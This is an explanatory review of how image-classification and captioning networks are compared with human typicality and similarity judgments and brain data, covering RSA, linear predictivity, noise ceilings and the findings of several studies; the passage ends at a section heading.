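# How closely image-classification and captioning networks match human judgments, and what the match shows

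## What is compared when a network is compared with a person

An image network is a computer program that turns the pixels of a picture into an output, such as the label "dog" or the sentence "a dog asleep on a sofa". A training procedure shows the program many pictures and adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs are mostly right, so programmers do not write the rules themselves. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried for decades to work out how people label and describe pictures. When networks began to name everyday objects about as accurately as people do, in the 2010s, researchers started to ask whether networks and people do this in a similar way.

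Researchers soon found that networks trained only to label photographs also predicted, to some degree, activity in the visual cortex, how typical of its kind people find an object, and how memorable they find it, as Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths recount in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). "Correspondence" means any measured agreement between a network and people, whatever its cause. How much a correspondence reveals about people depends on what the researchers compared and how much they adjusted the network beforehand.

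### From pixels to label scores

A photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network processes them in layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes a single number, its activation. Typically, a unit takes a weighted sum of activations from the layer before and passes the result through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour in one part of the picture, while units in later layers tend to respond to textures, parts of objects and whole objects.

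Activations are also called features, and a layer's representation of an image is the full list of its activations for that image. In AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, the last layer before the output has 4,096 units, so it represents each image as a list of 4,096 numbers. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a wolf produce two such lists, and researchers can compute the distance between them. The output layer then produces one score for each permitted label, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

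A researcher can therefore compare a person with the network's top label, its whole set of scores, or the representation in any layer, and the choice affects how closely the two match. Peterson and colleagues compared AlexNet's layers with human similarity judgments and found that agreement rose with depth, peaked at the 4,096 numbers, and fell at the label probabilities.

The same vocabulary applies to brains. If a scanner or electrodes record responses at several hundred places in a brain region while someone looks at a picture, that list of responses is the region's representation of the picture. This use of the word is a little loose, because the rest of the brain may not use the recorded responses. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, pragmatically counts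 internal responses as representations insofar as they play a representation-like role in behaviour.

### What each kind of network learns to do

Two networks with the same layers can end up with different features if their training tasks differ.

A classification network learns to assign each image one label from a fixed list. The standard list comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the older studies use a version with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds. Training on it rewards features that distinguish terrier breeds, but not features that indicate whether a dog is asleep.

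Self-supervised networks learn without labels, from tasks that the training procedure creates from the images themselves. SimCLR, a common method, makes two randomly altered copies of a photograph (for example, by cropping or recolouring it) and trains the network to give the two copies similar representations that differ from those of other photographs. Other methods hide part of an image or video and train the network to fill in what is missing.

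An image-text contrastive network learns from pictures and the words that accompany them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known one, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One half of CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for each text. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 images and their texts, so every image has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and text belong together and less similar when they don't.

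CLIP matches images with text and does not write captions, though people sometimes describe it as if it did. A captioning network takes an image and generates a sentence, normally one word at a time, with each word depending on the image and the words before it. Radford and colleagues began with a network of this kind but gave it up because it learned too slowly. It took three times as long to learn to recognise ImageNet's categories as a simpler system that predicted which words occur in the text but not their order. Replacing word prediction in the simpler system with the matching task made learning another four times as efficient.

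Researchers also compare caption embeddings with human data, much as they compare image features. A caption embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a caption. The caption may come from a captioning network or a person. If it comes from a person, the comparison involves no image network.

Networks trained on different tasks usually differ in other ways too. CLIP was trained on several hundred times as many images as a standard ImageNet classifier, so if CLIP matches people better, the reason could be the language in its training or simply the larger and more varied set of images.

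### What people contribute

The simplest human data are ratings. An experimenter shows a photograph and asks how good an example of a dog it is, or shows two and asks how alike they are. Peterson and colleagues used 120 photographs in each of six domains, such as animals and furniture, and had people rate every pair within a domain from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Each domain had 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people.

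Rating every pair soon becomes unaffordable as the collection grows, and numbers on a scale mean different things to different people. Many studies therefore use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. One widely used set of 1,854 objects allows about a billion different triplets. No experiment covers them all, so researchers collect a sample and fit a model that predicts the rest. Category choices are a further source: people pick a label from a short list, often after a very brief glimpse, and the experimenter records the mistakes as well as the hits. (Error consistency, a measure of how far two observers fail on the same images, uses the mistakes.)

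Brain data come mainly from three kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain in small cubes called voxels. Each voxel's signal combines the activity of a very large number of neurons and takes seconds to rise and fall. Electrodes record single neurons or small clusters with millisecond timing, but surgeons have to implant them, so most such recordings come from monkeys. Many are from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Its timing is as fine as that of electrodes, but it locates activity much less precisely. It can be used on healthy volunteers.

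### Same answers, same structure, same mechanism

Someone who reports that a network "corresponds" to people may be making any of three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest claim about a match between a network and a person is that they give the same answers, as when both label an image "wolf". A stronger claim is that they share a similarity structure, so that images the person judges similar also lie close together in the network's representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of methods for comparing networks with one another, draws a parallel distinction between functional similarity, which concerns outputs, and representational similarity, which concerns the layers in between. Each kind of similarity gives only a partial view. The strongest claim is that the network and the person share a mechanism, meaning that they reach the result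 using the same features and computations.

None of these guarantees the next. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting algorithms that return identical lists by quite different steps. Different answers are more informative than matching ones, because two systems that answer differently about the same image must differ in their representations, in the step from representation to answer, or in both.

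Comparing which images a network and a person treat as similar gives more evidence of how each works than comparing their answers, but it doesn't establish that they work the same way. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together; for example, things shaped like elephants have elephant skin. A system that relied on texture could therefore arrange such photographs in much the same way as one that relied on shape, and a comparison using those photographs alone would not distinguish the two.

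### Representational similarity analysis

Shared structure is hard to measure unit by unit because no one knows which of AlexNet's 4,096 units, if any, corresponds to which voxel in a brain region. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a method that doesn't require matching them. The method, also called representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise dissimilarities over the same images.

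Researchers show both systems the same images. For each system, they compute how different the representations of each pair of images are, for example as 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of numbers, or as the straight-line distance between them. Human judgments need no computation, because the ratings already measure how different the images seem. The result for each system is a table with the images along both sides, zeros on the diagonal, and the same values above the diagonal as below it. The researchers keep one half of each table and correlate one system's half with the other's.

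Four photographs, of a dog, a wolf, a car and a lorry, form six pairs. Suppose people rank the pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6), and a network gives the distances below. The network's distance between the dog and the car is smaller than its distance between the car and the lorry, perhaps because the dog and the car are both on a driveway.

| Pair | People's rank | Network's distance | Network's rank | Distance squared |
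|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| car–lorry | 2 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.12 |
| dog–car | 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.09 |
| dog–lorry | 4 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.36 |
| wolf–car | 5 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.64 |
| wolf–lorry | 6 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.49 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written rho, measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. When there are no ties, rho = 1 − 6D / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of items ranked and D is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here m is 6 and the rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so D is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

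Squaring the network's distances, as in the last column, changes the gaps between them a lot but not their order, so the ranks stay the same and rho is still 0.89. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves, would fall from 0.93 to 0.90 if people's ranks were treated as distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations for this reason. An fMRI signal may distort the underlying neural distances in unknown ways, so it seems safer to require a model to predict only their order.

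The choice of correlation can determine which model scores best. Some models predict many ties, for instance that all animals are equally alike. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a known model and scored several candidates against it. With Spearman's rho, two crude category models that predict many ties scored higher than the model that had generated the data. The true model scored highest when they used Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation that handles ties differently.

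Real studies use many more than four images, because the labels on four images can be rearranged in only 24 ways, too few to tell a real match from a chance one. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) compared a classification network with fMRI and MEG recordings from 15 people who viewed 118 photographs, which form 6,903 pairs. The fMRI tables showed where in the brain the network's structure appeared, and the MEG tables showed when. RSA made this possible because a table of dissimilarities has the same format whatever instrument it comes from. Researchers have also used it to compare electrode recordings from monkey IT cortex with fMRI from the equivalent human region.

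### Linear predictivity, and what fitting adds

The main alternative to RSA does try to connect units with voxels, by letting the data decide the connections. Linear predictivity is how well a fitted weighted sum of network features predicts neural responses to images that played no part in the fitting. For each voxel or neuron, the researcher looks for one weight per feature such that

predicted response = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₖ × featureₖ

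comes as close as possible to the response actually recorded.

Fitting the weights is difficult because there are usually more features than images. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) reduced each network layer to 5,919 features and had 1,000 short video clips to fit on. With nearly six times as many weights as clips, ordinary regression can reproduce the recorded responses perfectly, including the noise, without learning anything that generalises. Ridge regression instead minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. This keeps the weights small unless larger ones reduce the errors by more than they add to the penalty. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data, testing on the rest, and keeping the value that predicts best. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values, from a billionth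 to a billion. The reported score is then computed on held-out material, which in their study was 102 further clips.

RSA in its basic form is an unfitted comparison. It uses the network's features as they are, so each counts in proportion to how much it varies. In a fitted comparison, the researcher first adjusts the features to the human data, which gives the network far more freedom to match that data. Suppose one feature separates animals from vehicles but varies little, while a thousand others vary a lot with the background. The unfitted distances will mostly reflect backgrounds. A regression can give the animal feature more weight and the others less, and the same network will then appear to match human judgments closely.

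Muttenthaler and colleagues give an extreme example in which one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression scores the two as identical, since both signals can be read out from either system. RSA scores them as very dissimilar. If each system has 100 equally sensitive neurons, two images that differ by one unit in signal A alone are separated by a squared distance of 99 in the first system and 1 in the second. Both results are correct, because regression tests whether a weighted sum can extract the information, while RSA tests whether the information dominates the representation.

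Peterson and colleagues first compared unaltered network features with human similarity ratings, then used ridge regression to give each feature its own weight and scored the predictions on held-out pairs. The weighting nearly doubled the share of variance explained. But the weights transferred poorly between domains, and those learned on fruit were no use for animals. Testing on held-out data keeps memorised noise from raising the score, but part of the fitted score is still due to the human data used to set the weights.

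Fitted and unfitted scores can also give different pictures of how far networks still fall short of the brain. Höfling and colleagues compared networks' scores with the match between one person's brain and another's. The best networks reached or passed that level on linear predictivity in almost every visual region, but showed no such sign of having reached it on RSA. Brain-Score, the best-known public ranking of networks against primate neural responses and recognition behaviour, has relied heavily on linear predictivity, so its neural scores could make the remaining gap look smaller than RSA would.

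The two kinds of comparison are not sharply distinct. Most studies try several layers and report the best, which involves a little fitting even when the measure has no weights. Höfling and colleagues chose their layers on the training clips and scored them on the test clips, which keeps the choice from inflating the result.

### The noise ceiling

Human ratings and brain responses contain noise that no model can predict. If the same person rates the same pair of pictures on two days, the ratings differ somewhat, and fMRI responses to a repeated image differ much more. A correlation of 0.5 with such data could come from a poor model or an excellent one, depending on how noisy the data are. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach given that noise.

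One way to estimate it starts from split-half reliability. Divide the participants (or the repeated measurements) into two random halves, average within each half, and correlate the two averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.60. This figure understates the quality of the full data, because each half has only half the measurements. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

reliability of the full data = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75.

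If each half's average is true signal plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.60 between the halves implies that signal makes up 0.6 of each average's variance and noise makes up 0.4. Averaging the two halves leaves the signal variance unchanged and cuts the noise variance in half, to 0.2. Signal then makes up 0.6 out of 0.8, or 0.75, of the variance in the combined average.

So 0.75 is the correlation to expect between the full data and an equally large repeat of the experiment. Both datasets would contain noise. A perfect model would have none, so it would correlate with the data more strongly, at the square root of 0.75, or about 0.866. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* used this square-root version, averaged over 100 random splits of the participants.

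A corrected score is the raw score divided by the ceiling. A network that correlates at 0.70 with these data gets 0.70 / 0.866, or 0.81. It explains 0.49 of the total variance, which is 65% of the explainable 0.75. Dividing the correlation by 0.75 instead of its square root, 0.866, would give 0.93, so a corrected score is hard to interpret without knowing which ceiling was used.

RSA studies often use a different method, from Nili and colleagues, that estimates the ceiling as a range. The upper bound comes from correlating each person's dissimilarity table with the average of everyone's tables. It is slightly too high because each person's own noise is part of that average. The lower bound leaves each person out of the average they are compared with, and is slightly too low because the average then rests on less data. If the best model falls short of the range, it misses some structure in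 the data. If it reaches the range but the range is far below 1, the experiment needs better data before it can tell good models apart. Some researchers plot this ceiling next to the raw scores instead of dividing by it, as in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, which studies networks for sound rather than images.

If a researcher estimates the ceiling by splitting one person's repeated measurements, only that person's inconsistency counts as noise. Splitting or leaving out people also counts real differences between individuals as noise, which lowers the ceiling, so a network can reach it without capturing anything particular to any one person. A low ceiling can also make a weak match look strong. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.20 by a ceiling of 0.25 gives a corrected score of 0.80, even though the model accounts for only 4% of the variance in the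 data. Any error in the estimated ceiling also carries over into the corrected score.

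## Typicality: does a network find the same examples good examples?

Most people would call both a German Shepherd and a Pekinese dogs, but they would pick the German Shepherd as the better example. Psychologists use the term typicality for how well an item fits people's idea of its category. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, gave participants the same example, calling the German Shepherd a very "doggy dog", and told them that such judgments have nothing to do with which dog they would rather own. Participants then rated pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one).

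Rosch and Mervis also proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category and lacks the attributes of other categories. To test the first part, they had other people list the attributes of each pictured object, and gave an object a higher score the more category members shared its attributes. The rank correlations between these scores and the typicality ratings ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. So typicality follows quite closely from shared attributes, at least when people have named them, but an image network receives only the pixels.

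Classification accuracy doesn't measure typicality, because it records only whether a label is right. A network could correctly label a Pekinese and a more typical dog and still treat them as equally good examples of a dog. Confidence, the probability a network assigns to a label, is graded, but training pushes it towards 1 for every dog, including the Pekinese. Experiments are needed to show whether confidence still varies with typicality.

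Typical images can be less memorable than untypical ones. Atzert, Děchtěrenko and colleagues (2025), in *Untypical scene exemplars are easier to remember, but harder to categorize*, had 90 people categorise photographs of indoor scenes and later pick them out from new ones. People categorised the typical scenes faster and more accurately, but remembered them less well. In *Drawings of THINGS*, a study of drawings of 1,854 kinds of object, typical objects yielded more recognisable drawings, but memorable objects did not.

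### The first test on photographs of objects

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, asked whether classification networks learn typicality without being trained on it. There was some reason to doubt this, because people in laboratory studies who learn two categories by predicting labels tend to learn what separates the categories, and less about what a typical member is like. But Lake and colleagues suggested that with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it may be easier to learn 1,000 prototypes (one typical pattern per category) than 499,500 rules for telling each pair apart.

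Lake and colleagues chose eight familiar ImageNet categories and found 16 photographs for each through Google, covering as wide a range as possible. None came from ImageNet's training set, since a network might score a photograph highly just because it had trained on it. Thirty people in the US rated every photograph on a seven-point scale, using Rosch and Mervis's instructions. The raters agreed closely, with a mean split-half rank correlation of 0.92, which Lake and colleagues used as an approximate upper bound for any model. That bound is a little low, since the Spearman-Brown correction puts the reliability of all 30 raters' averages at about 0.96. With either figure, noise in the ratings explains little of the gap between the networks' scores and people's ratings.

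The three networks were AlexNet and two related networks, OverFeat and GoogLeNet. For comparison, Lake and colleagues used an older kind of classifier based on SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing small patches of an image. The classifier counts how often each of 1,000 kinds of patch occurs and learns from ImageNet which counts go with which category.

They took two measures of typicality from each network. The raw score for category j is a weighted sum of the activations x in the last layer before the output:

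yⱼ = w₁ⱼ × x₁ + w₂ⱼ × x₂ + …

The contrast score also depends on how well the image fits every other category. It is the probability the network assigns to category j, which a function called softmax computes from all 1,000 raw scores:

zⱼ = exp(yⱼ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(y₁₀₀₀))

Suppose two photographs of coffee mugs both have a raw mug score of 8. The strongest rival category for each is "bucket", which scores 3 for the first photograph and 8 for the second, and all other categories score far lower. The two mugs are equally typical on the raw measure, but the first scores exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(3)), or about 0.99, on the contrast measure, and the second scores 0.50. The two measures can also rank mugs in different orders. A third mug with a raw score of only 6, whose strongest rival scores 0, has a contrast score of 0.998, so it ranks below the first mug on the raw measure and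 above it on the contrast measure.

These are the rank correlations between people's average ratings and the contrast scores:

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | SIFT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
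| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Averaging the three networks' predictions raised the mean slightly, to 0.71, but models that start from human descriptions or similarity ratings usually exceed 0.80.

With raw scores the means were 0.65 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.69 for GoogLeNet, so the two measures fitted about equally well. The results therefore didn't show whether an object seems less typical when it resembles another category, as Rosch and Mervis held. Even if one measure had fitted clearly better, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the raw score also partly reflects contrast with other categories. Training adjusts a network to make the right label more probable than the others, so features that mugs share with buckets may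 add little to the raw mug score.

The networks clearly failed on teapots. With 16 images, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and no network came close. Inconsistent raters can't be the reason, since even the least reliable category, soap dispensers, had a split-half correlation of 0.85. Lake and colleagues offer no explanation. Teapots also account for GoogLeNet's lower mean. Over the other seven categories, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet average 0.72, 0.73 and 0.72. With so few categories, a single one can decide which network comes last. Much larger sets of human data exist for scenes. *Estimating scene typicality from human ratings and image features* (2012) reports typicality rankings for more than 120,000 images.

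GoogLeNet was much better at naming objects than the other two networks. In the annual ImageNet contest, a group of GoogLeNets failed to include the right label in its five guesses on 6.7% of images, compared with 16.4% for a group of AlexNets. But GoogLeNet had no comparable lead on typicality. The SIFT baseline did much worse on typicality, but it was both a less accurate classifier and a different kind of system. Lake and colleagues had no equally accurate classifier of another kind, so they couldn't tell which difference explained the worse result.

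They also looked for the depth at which the agreement appears. For each layer of OverFeat and AlexNet, they averaged the representations of a category's 1,300 training images to make a prototype, then scored each new photograph by how closely its representation lined up with the prototype. Agreement with people rose steadily with depth and again averaged 0.67 at the top layer. Every layer's prototype came from the same 1,300 images, so a large number of examples isn't enough to produce human-like typicality without the more complex features of the later layers.

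### Bananas, pillows and where typicality comes from

A mean correlation of 0.67 leaves plenty of disagreement, and some of it is systematic. People gave their best ratings to yellow bananas without spots, while OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. People's ratings also favoured standard white envelopes more strongly than OverFeat's scores did.

Lake and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the bananas with an ideal. Barsalou (1985) had shown experimentally that typicality depends both on ideals and on what category members are like on average (*Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*). An ideal often reflects what people want from a category. For example, the ideal diet food has no calories, though almost no food meets that standard. Labeled photographs give a network no information about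 which bananas are good to eat, and most real bananas have blemishes.

The banana result has other possible explanations, though. Some raters may have thought that a plantain is not really a banana. Shoppers may also see a larger share of clean yellow bananas than ImageNet contains, in which case experience would explain the difference without an ideal.

The training data more easily explains the result for pillows. People rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, and OverFeat reversed the order. Lake and colleagues noticed that ImageNet's training set has surprisingly few bed pillows. If that caused the reversal, the network learned what is typical of its training images, which differ from what people have seen. Adding photographs of bed pillows should then bring its ratings closer to people's. Adding photographs of ordinary bananas would not help if people's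 ratings reflect an ideal that ordinary bananas fail to meet. Retraining networks on altered collections could test both predictions, but Lake and colleagues used only networks that others had already trained.

Some misses happened simply because OverFeat confused one category with another. It scored a red bathtub higher as a dining table than as a bathtub, and a blue mug higher as a bucket than as a mug.

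### Whether newer networks do better

Networks have become far better at labelling images since 2015, but there is little evidence that they predict typicality any better. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) tested AlexNet alongside much newer networks on 27 categories, such as birds and kitchen utensils. AlexNet's mean rank correlation with the human data was 0.140. The highest was 0.146, for ViT-Huge, a large vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and combines information across all of them).

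Both figures are far below Lake and colleagues' 0.67, but the two studies measured different things. Vemuri and colleagues counted an item as typical if many people named it when given 30 seconds to list members of its category, and nobody rated the pictures. To get a network's prediction, they averaged its representations of several pictures of each item and measured how close that average was to the average for the whole category. The results depended heavily on which pictures they used. When they used a single random picture per bird with one older network, the correlation ranged from −0.247 to 0.469 over 100 tries.

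How readily people name an item probably depends on how they talk about it as well as on how it looks, and models that process only words did much better on this test. The best one that Vemuri and colleagues tried, MiniLM, reached 0.429. CLIP, the image-text contrastive network, reached 0.265 from images and 0.412 from its text half alone. Combining MiniLM with AlexNet gave 0.50, but they scored this combination on the same data they had fitted it to, where adding a second predictor can't lower the score. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* that the chatbot model GPT-4o-mini, given only words, had a mean correlation of 0.69 with English-language data of the same kind in eight categories. A low score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence about how well an image network captures typical appearance.

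Studies that use people's judgments of images, or their responses to them, find a closer match. Atzert and colleagues found that a 4,096-unit layer of AlexNet strongly predicted people's typicality ratings of indoor scenes, as did qualities that people named, such as cosiness and the number of windows. *What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) compared 42 networks trained on ImageNet and found that they largely agreed with one another, and with people, about which examples are typical. Since the networks agreed despite their different designs, the training images they share may matter more than the design.

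The amount of training data may matter too. *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* (Durovic, Mur and colleagues, 2026) used response times instead of ratings. People saw a photograph of an action such as cooking or golf for 300 milliseconds and judged whether a word matched it. They accepted the right word faster when the photograph was closer to the average for its own action in CLIP's representation. They took longer to reject a wrong word when the photograph was closer to the average for another action, which resembles the contrast effect that Lake and colleagues could not isolate.

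Durovic and colleagues also tested a smaller CLIP and an image-only SimCLR network. These two had the same visual design and were trained on the same 15 million images, compared with 400 million for the large CLIP. Both predicted response times less well than the large CLIP did. The smaller CLIP also learned from captions, so training on text can't by itself explain the large CLIP's advantage.

### Prototypes, stored examples or a classifier's boundary

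Even if a network predicted typicality accurately, that would not show how people judge it. According to prototype theory, people compare a new item with an average of the category members they have met, while exemplar theory says they compare it with individual members stored in memory. A classification network learns a boundary between categories instead of explicitly making either comparison. Its score for a category rises as an image moves further onto that category's side of the boundary.

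The accounts can differ about lamps, for example. Suppose height is the only feature that matters, and half of all lamps are table lamps about 40 cm tall and the other half are floor lamps about 160 cm tall. Suppose also that the classifier has learned to tell lamps from candles, which are shorter.

| Account | What raises an item's score | Most typical lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Closeness to the category average | 100 cm, a height that hardly any lamp has |
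| Exemplar | Many stored members nearby | 40 cm or 160 cm |
| Classifier boundary | Distance from the boundary, on the category's side | The tallest lamp available |

Lake and colleagues' results fit more than one of these accounts. Their raw score is a classifier's weighted sum, but they point out that it also measures similarity to a prototype if the weights store one. Scoring images against explicit averages gave the same mean of 0.67 at the top layer.

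*From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) compares the three accounts by combining each with representations from five vision transformers, making 15 models. The transformers were an ImageNet classifier, CLIP, SimCLR, DINOv2 (which also learns without labels) and SLIP (which combines CLIP's training with SimCLR's). The human data came from an earlier experiment in which about 30 people per category saw five images and chose the most and least typical. Inbar and Golan kept the 785 categories in which all five images clearly belonged.

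There are 20 ways to choose a most and a least typical image out of five, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. For each of these pairs, a model subtracts the score of the "least typical" image from that of the "most typical" one, and softmax turns the 20 differences into probabilities. The best of the 15 models predicted 15.3% of people's choices. Inbar and Golan estimated the noise ceiling at 32.75% by leaving out one person at a time, so the best model closed a little over a third of the gap between chance and the ceiling.

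The leading model combined the prototype account with the ImageNet classifier's features, but its lead over the alternatives was not consistently significant. Its features may also have had an advantage, because the classifier's training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which Inbar and Golan took their category examples. The classifier-boundary models labelled images most accurately but were not the best at predicting typicality.

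The 15 models scored close together even though their predictions differ enough to tell them apart, as Inbar and Golan showed by simulation. They generated artificial choices from each model in turn and scored all 15 against them. Only the model that had generated the choices reached the ceiling. Every model fell well short of the ceiling when scored against real people's choices, which suggests that they all fail to capture a good part of what people do, and to a similar degree.

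Weighting each feature to fit people's choices did not help either. The gains disappeared on new data, perhaps because each category had only one set of five images. Inbar and Golan recommend collecting many more judgments, possibly on images synthesised with the models' help. Other researchers have compared prototype and exemplar models using people's choices between categories, which are a different kind of evidence.

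## Similarity: do networks and people find the same images alike?

Similarity can be judged between any two images, including images from different categories, whereas typicality compares an image with its own category. A lizard may share its colour with a fern, but a lizard and a lion are both animals, so anyone judging which pair is more alike must decide how much colour and category each count. A network's distances also depend on how much each feature counts, and features that vary a lot count more than those that vary little. So when a network's distances don't match a person's judgments, the network may lack a feature that the person uses, or it may have the feature but give it too little weight.

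### Three ways of asking people

The most direct method is to ask people to rate how alike two images are, but people use the rating scale in different ways. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that people may also be unable to put a number on how alike two things seem.

Another method is to have people arrange images on a screen, with similar images close together. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) used data from 16 people who each spent an hour arranging 92 photographs of objects. The first arrangement included all 92, which gave 4,186 distances. For each later arrangement, a program picked about 16 photographs for which the evidence about similarity was still weak. A flat screen limits what people can express, because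 four images can't all be equally far apart on it, even if they seem equally different. Seeing many images together may also encourage people to sort them by category, and 15 of the 16 participants said they had done so.

The odd-one-out task needs no rating scale or screen layout. By picking the odd one out of three images, a person also identifies the pair they find most alike. The best-known data of this kind use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart and colleagues (2020) collected 1.46 million responses to THINGS triplets from 5,301 people online. Each response shows which pair is closest but not by how much, so a single response can't distinguish a triplet with an obvious answer, such as cat, dog and candelabra, from one without, such as knife, table and candelabra.

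Random sets of images can also produce nearly random answers. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, showed people an image surrounded by eight others and asked for the two most similar to it. If the nine images were, say, a fire engine, a banana, a squid and six other unrelated things, people would have little basis for choosing. Roads and Love therefore used a program to select the sets it predicted would be most informative.

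### Scoring a network on the odd-one-out task

The network's odd one out follows from a simple rule. The researcher computes the similarity of each of the three pairs from the network's representations and keeps the most similar pair. The remaining image is the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations x:

cosine similarity = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (length of xᵢ × length of xⱼ)

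Here xᵢ · xⱼ is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the person's.

Guessing gives a score of one third. The highest possible score is well below 100%, because people disagree. To measure this disagreement, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets. If 15 of 25 people pick the candelabra, six the knife and four the table, a model's best choice is the candelabra, which matches 60% of the responses. Across the whole sample, the highest possible score was 67.22%, give or take about one point. A score of 50% is about halfway between chance and that maximum.

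### What networks matched before any fitting

Peterson and colleagues found that networks' unaltered features matched people's similarity ratings of image pairs quite well for some kinds of object and poorly for others. The best of their networks, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier called VGG, explained 58% of the variance in the ratings for animals but only 19% for furniture. A network trained without labels to generate images did worse than simple hand-designed descriptions of edges and patches.

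The unaltered features captured close resemblances better than broad groupings. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, had already mapped the animal photographs so that similar ones lay close together, making one map from VGG's features and another from human judgments. The VGG map had zebras next to other zebras but lacked the major divisions between kinds of animal that appeared on the human map.

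Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of networks and found almost no relation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its score on the THINGS triplets (a correlation of 0.099). The triplet format doesn't explain this, because more accurate networks did much better on triplets whose answers came from the broad classes of another labelled image collection. Roads and Love likewise found that more complex networks with better benchmark results were no closer to people's judgments. However, Marjieh and colleagues (2022) compared 611 networks and found a weak correlation between a network's size and its agreement with human ratings.

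Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks that differed in one respect at a time to separate the possible causes. Networks with the same design got clearly different scores when they were trained on different objectives. Changing only the design made little difference to the score, even when ImageNet accuracy differed a lot. Among self-supervised networks, SimCLR and one other, which both learn by contrasting each photograph with others, matched people better than three that don't, although those three were more accurate on ImageNet. The number of parameters made no visible difference.

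These results make sense given how labelling is scored. A classifier must separate dogs from fish, but its score doesn't depend on placing dogs nearer to fish than to lorries. It can therefore become more accurate by separating its 1,000 categories more cleanly, without arranging them any more like people do.

The layer that best matches human judgments also depends on the training objective. Peterson and colleagues found that agreement fell at AlexNet's final probabilities. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that in networks trained with the standard objective, the raw label scores, before conversion to probabilities, matched people better than the layer below. The two findings are compatible because the conversion reduces most of the 1,000 scores to nearly zero, which discards much of the information about how an image resembles other categories.

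### Reweighting the features

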